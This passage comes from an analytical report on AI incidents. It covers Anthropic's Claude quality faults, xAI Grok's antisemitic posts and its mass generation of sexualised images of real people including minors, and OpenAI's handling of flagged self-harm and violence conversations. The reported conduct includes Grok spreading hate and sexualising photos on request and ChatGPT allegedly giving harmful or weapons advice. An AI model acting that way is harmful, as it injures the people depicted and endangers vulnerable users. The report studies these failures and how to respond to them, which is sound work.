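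Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. These limits protect people who discuss private matters with Claude, but they also kept engineers from seeing many of the faulty answers they needed. Investigators can ask users to submit faulty answers, but a user who would notice odd code may never realise that medical advice was bad.

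### Records that would have shortened the search

Anthropic may have had many of the relevant facts in its systems, but it had trouble linking them to complaints. Each fault suggests a fact a company should be able to look up for any answer a user complains about.

| Recorded with each answer | What it would have helped to show |
|---|---|
| Model version | Sonnet 4 was still producing stray characters after the Opus models had recovered |
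| Server type | Bad answers to short questions came from servers meant for long inputs |
| Hardware platform | The stray characters and the missing words both came from TPUs |
| Software build | The bad answers began with a particular deployment |
| Routing decision | A short request went to a long-input server, and its follow-ups stayed there |

Engineers can count these fields without reading any conversation. Suppose Anthropic had received 200 complaints about Sonnet 4 in mid-August, when 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers. If the misrouting was unrelated to the problem, one or two of the complaints should have involved misrouted requests. Twenty would have been a strong clue that the misrouting was part of the problem.

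A dated record of every change, which OpenAI also needed, should include even changes to routing, settings and compilers that nobody expects to alter the model's answers. Engineers comparing such a record with a graph of complaints would have suspected the load-balancing change of 29 August early on. They should also have recorded what the December workaround did and what to test before removing it, although they didn't know everything it was doing.

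The second and third faults began within about a day of each other and on the same kind of chip, so dates alone would not have been enough to tell them apart. Engineers would have had to compare models and reverse one change at a time. AI tools can help with part of this work. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie describes these tools as extremely good at reading logs but still weak at telling a cause from a coincidence.

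OpenAI tried a similar approach in October 2025, after users complained that its programming tool Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. The team also looked for links between hourly user retention and factors such as the model, software build, time of day, server cluster and hardware. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it.

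The Codex team found several small faults but no single large one that explained the complaints. One bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. To a user this would look much like Claude's stray characters, but it came from code that restricts the form of the model's output. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also found that one symptom can have several causes, based on Microsoft's records of serious incidents. Strange output might come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse, so an investigator whose log records only the symptom has many possible causes to check.

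### The fixes, and another set of faults in 2026

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service and to build tools that help engineers investigate users' complaints without weakening privacy.

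Some outside engineers wanted more basic checks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check that one small piece of code works. An obvious check to add is one that automatically compares the approximate and exact methods. It might still have missed a bug that depended on what else the chip was doing, so Anthropic would have needed the live evaluations as well.

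Seven months later, Anthropic published another post-mortem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, traces a new round of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed the decision on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
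- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user came back after an hour away. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model through the system prompt to keep its messages short. This hurt the quality of its code, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

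The 2025 fixes seem to have helped in the area they covered. Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API (the connection through which other companies' software uses Claude) and the systems running the models were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it needed weeks to find faults in those systems. Anthropic does not say whether the continuous evaluations were the reason.

The new faults were elsewhere, but Anthropic had similar trouble detecting them. It began looking into complaints in early March but again struggled to distinguish them from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic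 took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no visible problem with the short-message instruction. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. On the 500-question test imagined above, a drop of three points would be hard to tell from chance. A team that relies on evaluations therefore needs enough questions, and the right kinds, to detect the smallest decline it would want to stop.

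Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more staff use the exact version customers get. Changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, with a waiting period to watch for problems. These measures come closer to a release gate than the 2025 fixes did, because they apply before a change reaches everyone.

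Anthropic's early replies made matters worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency. Yet in its own post-mortem, it said that users' feedback and reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the faults.

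InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the model had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. Another user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. A public version number and change history for the prompt would make such a dispute easy to settle and let customers check whether their problems began with a change at Anthropic.

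## xAI's Grok: a faulty update in July 2025 and sexualised images in January 2026

xAI, the AI company run by Elon Musk, promised in May 2025 to publish the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, after somebody tampered with the chatbot's instructions. People can use Grok through its own website and app. It also replies publicly to people who mention its account on X, the social network that xAI owns.

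In July 2025 an update led Grok's account to post antisemitic material for about 16 hours, until xAI switched off its replies. In January 2026 users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. X took 16 days to block this on its own platform and never fully stopped it elsewhere. The July posts came from a fault that xAI could remove, whereas the image editor was doing what users asked.

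### The prompt changes of May and July 2025

According to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo, someone changed the prompt for Grok's X account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, whoever made the change bypassed the company's code review for prompts.

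Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI then promised to publish its prompts so that the public could comment on every change, to stop employees from editing them without a review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

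Two of these measures guard against somebody editing the prompt, but in July the harmful instructions came from a code update. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that handles a request before it reaches the model, and the update brought back instructions that the company had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the explanation that xAI posted on 11 July. By the morning of 8 July Grok was praising Hitler, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the bad replies that morning and started to investigate.

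Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff had noticed. Containment was also partial, because xAI froze Grok's account on X but users could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Leaving private chat open was defensible if the old instructions affected only the X account, especially as a private reply reaches far fewer people.

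xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions, as Anthropic later did with its own prompt, and blamed three lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these lines in place, xAI concluded, Grok went along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The company deleted the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

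Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. Musk said on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget notes that it sometimes made Nazi references unprompted. xAI's longer account partly explains this, because Grok could have picked up the tone from other people's posts in the same thread. The timing is harder to explain. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, days before the update it blamed. The new text included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

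That line is not among the three that xAI identified. The old instructions may have caused the whole problem, or the old and new ones may have reinforced each other, as OpenAI suspected the separate changes in its sycophantic update had done. xAI could have tested this by running the same threads with and without the July line, but it reported no such comparison in its explanation.

The July incident also showed that publishing a prompt file doesn't let readers see instructions that other code adds afterwards. A log that stores only that file would omit them too, so it has to record the final text sent to the model. With that record, an engineer could have compared the prompt behind a reply from the afternoon of 7 July with the prompt behind one from the next morning and seen the extra lines at once.

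### The image editor and the first study of its use

The Independent reports that on 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Anyone could reply to a picture and ask Grok to "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result publicly. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days starting that day, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

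The research group AI Forensics published the first detailed study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had made, all from 25 December to 1 January and without filtering for content. Bouchaud used a language model to sort the posts and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. A second model, from Google's Gemini family, recorded whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing.

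People appeared in 94% of the images. Of the images with people, 55% showed somebody in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and about four-fifths of these showed women. Bouchaud puts the share of all images showing minimal attire at 53%. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions.

About 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud went through these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. In most of the other examples, a teenager had posted her own picture with a harmless request, and men in the replies then asked Grok to sexualise or degrade it, which it did.

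The study does not measure consent. Some of the people shown in minimal attire may have been invented, or may have asked for the picture themselves. But people routinely directed Grok at someone else's post: 97.5% of the replies that mentioned it came from users who had not written the original post. Those replies include ordinary questions as well as image requests, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many images were abusive. We can also learn little about the peak from this sample, because half of its eight days came before the editing feature and only two came after Musk's picture.

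### How many images there were

Two larger estimates followed on 22 January, one from Conger and colleagues and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, drawn at random |
| Dates of those images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January |
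| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of all images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. It describes its figure as conservative. The CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Revealing clothing included swimwear, which helps explain the higher share. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on X, and a court dismissed the case. The newspaper's separate count makes it unlikely that this dispute explains the CCDH's result.

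The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's raw numbers. The CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, and the same proportion of 4.6 million images is about 3 million. It found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to just over 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. According to Red Hot Cyber, people checked all the images of children by hand, so misclassification by software is less of a concern for that estimate.

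AFP points out that the CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the person shown. Yet the OECD's incident monitor describes them as "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images", in a summary it labels as AI-generated (OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026)). Most of the images were probably non-consensual, but nobody had measured how many. Anyone who copies an outside estimate into an incident log should also copy the definition of what was counted.

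Outsiders had to estimate because they could see only what Grok posted in public. X and xAI could count the requests, including private ones in Grok's app.

### Four steps of containment

X began by warning users at the start of January, when its safety account wrote that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (quoted in TechSpot, 2026). The threat of suspension may have deterred some people, but Grok still made the images, and X acted only afterwards. The warning also did not cover images that were humiliating but legal.

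On 8 January X restricted image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for premium features (The Independent gives 9 January). Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly. But paying users could still alter photographs of strangers, so X had reduced the number of people who could cause the harm without prohibiting the practice.

Under the third step, taken on 14 January, Grok's X account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, in any country, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that images of people in minimal attire had fallen from around half of Grok's output on X to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Because the share had already fallen by the day before the block, the earlier limit to paying users probably contributed.

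Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block also covered only Grok's account on X, which left a larger gap. On Grok's own website and app, AI Forensics could get far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity. A user could make an image there and post it anywhere.

As its fourth step, X said it would "geoblock" the creation of images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever such images were illegal, for users of both X and Grok. This block depends on where the user is, but the person in the photograph may be in another country. On Grok's app, a man in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman in Britain.

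Preventing Grok from generating new images would not remove those it had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible, Red Hot Cyber reports. Even after X had removed a post, people could open the image through its direct link. A team dealing with harmful images therefore has to track the image files and their copies as well as the posts, and it should keep the incident open after the model stops making new images.

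The gaps in Grok's restrictions persisted. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters had also found Grok making sexualised images of people even when the user said that those people had not consented.

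In the first days of January, X could have taken the simpler step of withdrawing the editing feature altogether and working out the detailed rules afterwards. This would have returned the service to roughly its state on 28 December. People who used the editor harmlessly would have lost it for a while, but the CCDH's figures imply an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day. xAI had accepted a similar disruption in July, when it stopped Grok's account from replying to anyone, including users who had asked it ordinary questions.

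### Whether X assessed the risk first

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users, which X did. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users share content with each other. Around the same time, SpaceDaily reports, several countries banned Grok, including Indonesia and Malaysia, which both later restored access.

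Most of Ofcom's questions concern how X dealt with illegal content, such as whether it took images down quickly, but one concerns the decision to release. The Act requires a platform to assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, and to update that assessment "before making any significant changes" to the service. A separate, similar duty covers risks to children. Both duties apply while the company can still change or cancel the feature, whereas reporting deadlines in AI laws start after something has gone wrong.

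The editor was arguably a significant addition, even though Grok could already make images, because it let strangers use photographs of real people and Grok published each result to an audience, often under the victim's own post. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm CMS, makes the related point that building Grok into X gave a much wider audience the ability to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. An assessment that looked at image editing and public replies separately might have missed how they would work together.

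The danger was also easy to foresee. Governments have been trying to restrict apps that undress women in photographs since about 2019, and xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok in August 2025. A tester could have found the problem by uploading an ordinary photograph of a clothed adult and typing the same requests that users later typed. This was a simpler test than the one at OpenAI, where testers had struggled to describe a subtle change of tone.

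The European Commission is asking a similar question under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, published on 26 January 2026, says the Commission will examine whether X wrote a special risk assessment of Grok's functions and submitted it to the Commission before deploying them. The EU requires this for functions with a critical impact on a platform's risks.

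There is some evidence that X did not. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviews the three annual risk reports X has produced under that law and finds that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reported internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. X may still have written a separate, unpublished assessment of the image editor. Its reply of 9 January might show whether it did, but Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for that reply.

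The UK's duty has weaknesses as a check on releases. Companies do the assessment themselves, so the regulator may hear of a dangerous feature only from the news. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that Ofcom had not known what Grok did with such images until it investigated: "it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). The EU's version is better in this respect because the platform must submit the assessment beforehand.

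The other weakness is that the duty applies to X as a platform but mostly not to xAI as a developer. In February Ofcom explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search the internet and it cannot generate pornography. When the Act does cover a chatbot, images it makes without searching the internet are generally regulated only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, which X's main block had not covered either. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

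### The companies' replies and the state of the cases

Within four days of the July incident, xAI had apologised and named the faulty instructions. Its public response in January was much more limited. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts. *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that X declined to comment on Ofcom's investigation. When AFP emailed xAI about the CCDH's findings, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

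Musk said the UK wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Blocking a whole platform would restrict much lawful speech, and Ofcom acknowledges that the law sets a high bar for asking a court to order a block. The objection is weaker against the investigation itself, because Ofcom judges a platform's systems and does not order it to remove particular posts, and because sharing intimate images of people without their consent was already a crime in the UK.

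None of the three main European investigations has produced a published penalty over the images:

- **Ofcom** moved in October 2026 to the phase in which it decides whether X met its legal duties. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X then changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
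- **The Information Commissioner's Office**, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers the development of Grok as well as its deployment, including whether the companies built in safeguards against harmful altered images.
- **The European Commission** still had its case open on 3 December.

When Musk's company SpaceX filed to list its shares, it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced its existing ones, since the law already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service.

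## OpenAI and users in danger: deciding when a flagged conversation needs action

Chatbot users sometimes write about killing themselves or hurting other people. Some are in danger or pose a danger to others, while others are writing fiction, venting or asking about the news. The company's staff must decide whether to step in, usually knowing only what the user has typed. The company can't resolve these cases by restoring an older model, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the product may be working as built.

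Two cases involving OpenAI show how hard it is to decide when a flagged conversation needs action. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company over ChatGPT's part in his death. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and wounded 27, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

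### The steps from a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, describes most of what happens to a worrying conversation.

| Step | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Classifiers and other software scan what users write and how accounts behave |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context and look for patterns over time |
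| Severity decision | Reviewers dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria |
| Action on the account | OpenAI can ban the user and try to block the user's other accounts; the user can appeal |
| Help for the user | ChatGPT suggests crisis lines and professional help; OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents |
| Referral | OpenAI tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
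| Record of the decision | Not described |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. For example, ChatGPT can suggest a crisis line in its next reply, long before a reviewer reads the conversation.

In 2025 OpenAI treated danger to the user differently from danger to others. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published the same week that the Raine lawsuit was reported, described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm someone else. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

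### The Raine case

According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. It was more than 50% confident about 181 of them and more than 90% about 23, Tech Policy Press reports. These scores estimate whether a message concerns self-harm, not how likely the writer is to act, but hundreds of flags on one teenager's account are much stronger evidence of danger than a single flag.

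The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam's decline followed a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". The systems also seem to have missed the most urgent sign, the last image he sent. According to Courthouse News, his parents allege that it scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier messages gave ample reason for alarm. Software that scores each message or image separately can easily miss danger that emerges over many messages.

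If the complaint is right, the automatic flags never led to human review. OpenAI's published process at the time did not send self-harm flags to human reviewers, so more flags or higher scores would have made no difference.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes suggested crisis resources to Adam but often did not, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

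These are serious arguments about causation, but they are weaker as a defence of the response. A user who has received the same advice 100 times and is still talking about suicide probably needs a different kind of help. The number of times ChatGPT has suggested a crisis line to a user could trigger human review.

OpenAI has acknowledged two weaknesses in its safeguards. Safety training can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT may suggest a crisis line at first and give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI's classifiers also sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content they should have blocked. Testers can look for both faults before a release, but only if their test conversations are as long as those of real users in distress.

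The family also alleges that Sam Altman brought forward GPT-4o's 2024 launch to compete with Google, which made proper safety testing impossible (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In the amended complaint, they claim that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam died (Ostrovsky, 2025).

The parents asked for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to their teenager's and may receive a notice if software and human reviewers detect acute distress, though they can't read the conversations. OpenAI also said it might contact the police if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI has since added a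 feature for adults that can alert a contact they have chosen.

A flag about a teenager's distress can now reach a human reviewer and then a parent, which is an improvement. But both kinds of alert work only if someone has set them up beforehand, and a teenager who is hiding distress may not want to link accounts.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In O'Leary (2026), a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI describes how it handled the account in June 2025. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether its owner had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required.

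The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the user had written about scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to contact the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. The case still went much further than Raine's, because people reviewed the messages and OpenAI banned the user.

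The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made that decision. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, alleging in one complaint that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more people sued in September, alleging that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team (Bond, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called this false, saying that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations plays no part in such decisions.

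A note written in June 2025 recording who decided and why could settle much of this dispute. Such notes matter most when a company decides not to act, because a ban appears in the account's history, while a decision not to call the police may otherwise leave no record.

The ban also did little to contain the danger, because the user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a media report alleging that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice about weapons in the months before the attack. If that is true, the model's answers were part of the problem, as well as OpenAI's silence. Even a ban that works protects only the product, since the person may be just as dangerous afterwards and the company can no longer see what they are planning.

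OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring cases. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Altman apologised to the town in April, Fortune (2026) reports. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

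The letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, says that OpenAI began to refine its criteria with experts "several months ago". The work probably started before the attack, when the account was already banned and its case closed. The letter doesn't mention rechecking cases decided under the old criteria. When a company lowers its threshold, it should recheck at least the cases its staff had argued about, and this account would have been an obvious candidate.

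### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people, because real plans for violence are rare. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT has 10 million conversations in a week, and in 100 of them the user is really planning to hurt someone. A classifier that is right 99% of the time about both kinds of conversation will flag 99 of those 100, along with 1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 100,000. Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

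Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but reviewing 100,000 flags at five minutes each would take more than 200 full-time staff a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

OpenAI could make the classifier stricter. It would then flag only one harmless conversation in 10,000, but it would catch only 60 of the 100 real plans. The table compares the two settings, assuming reviewers recognise 90% of the real plans they read and dismiss 99% of the false alarms.

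| In one invented week | Sensitive classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real plans flagged, out of 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Real plans referred to the police | 89 | 54 |
| Harmless users referred to the police | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Real plans missed | 11 | 46 |

With the sensitive classifier, about 11 out of every 12 referrals concern someone who was not planning an attack. With the strict one, most referrals are correct, but nearly half of the dangerous users go unreported. Switching from the strict classifier to the sensitive one finds 35 more real plans but adds about 990 needless referrals, or 28 for each extra plan. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless referral does and how often a correct one prevents an attack.

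Real reviewers would probably do worse than the ones in this example. A violent short story that the software wrongly flags may mislead a person too, and even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed. But the example treats each conversation separately. Several independent flags on one account make real danger much more likely, though repeated flags aren't always independent, since a crime novelist could trigger the same mistake every day.

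### How low the threshold should be

The best argument for a low threshold is that the police may know things the company does not. According to The Wall Street Journal, officers had visited the Tumbler Ridge shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. That history and the violent messages OpenAI had would have looked more alarming together than separately.

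*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy. The claim may be true, but it is hard to prove because the police already knew about the shooter and the attack came eight months after the ban. The delay does show a weakness in requiring that violence be imminent. A user may describe violence long before choosing a date, so reviewers can be right that no attack is imminent and still miss the danger.

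In one Florida case, OpenAI referred a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he described plans to kill his former girlfriend. Detectives compared his chats with threatening texts he had sent her and arrested him in May 2026, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. The police could check the chats against evidence from the person at risk, which OpenAI's reviewers could not have done.

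Other referrals are harder to assess. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his young son. He spent 54 days in detention after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies were also missing from the records in the Florida case, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Without them, investigators can't see whether the chatbot encouraged the user or was playing a part in a story.

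OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police contact can cause. Many people objected when they learned in 2025 that it might report them to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, published in Futurism, collects their reactions. One of the main concerns is that armed officers with little training in calming people down can make a mental health crisis worse. Someone could also impersonate another user to send the police to that person's door. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raises the question of which police force OpenAI should call if it doesn't know where the user is.

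People may also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they think it could lead to a police visit. APPSO points out that users who censor themselves can hide the warning signs OpenAI is looking for. It likens the problem to *Tarasoff*, the California case which established that therapists may have to protect someone a patient threatens. But OpenAI's reviewers are reading a stranger's messages, while a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions at the next appointment.

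Much of this argument is easier to settle if each step has its own threshold. Including a crisis line in a reply does almost no harm if the user turns out to be fine, so a weak signal should be enough. Human review intrudes on the user's privacy but does not send anyone to their home, so repeated flags should be enough to trigger it even when every score is low. Contacting the police needs a higher threshold, and reviewers should first have to judge that the danger is credible. If the danger is credible but not imminent, a company could give a threat-assessment specialist a few days to decide and set a date to review the case again. In June 2025, that would have given OpenAI a third option besides calling the police immediately or closing the case.

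APPSO notes that US law permits but does not require companies to disclose conversations voluntarily in an emergency, so OpenAI sets its own threshold for disclosure. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the people who check safety are the same people who profit from the product, and argued for independent oversight. An outside rule would make companies more consistent, but if it punished only missed attacks, they would have a strong incentive to report almost everyone.

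OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports the company's announcement that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that it may pause an account after several such conversations. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose how many of the referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those figures. To judge OpenAI's threshold for referral, outsiders would need to know how many referrals the police found credible, and what a later check found in a sample of the cases OpenAI decided not to refer.

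## Microsoft's procedure: how the response to AI harm differs from security response

Microsoft handles harmful AI output with an adapted version of the procedure that security teams use for security breaches. *Incident response for AI*, a 2026 Microsoft blog post, describes the procedure, and a companion guide, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, adds time limits and conditions for closing an incident. Microsoft has a lot of relevant experience because it runs AI products such as Copilot and hosts OpenAI's models for business customers.

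### What carries over from security

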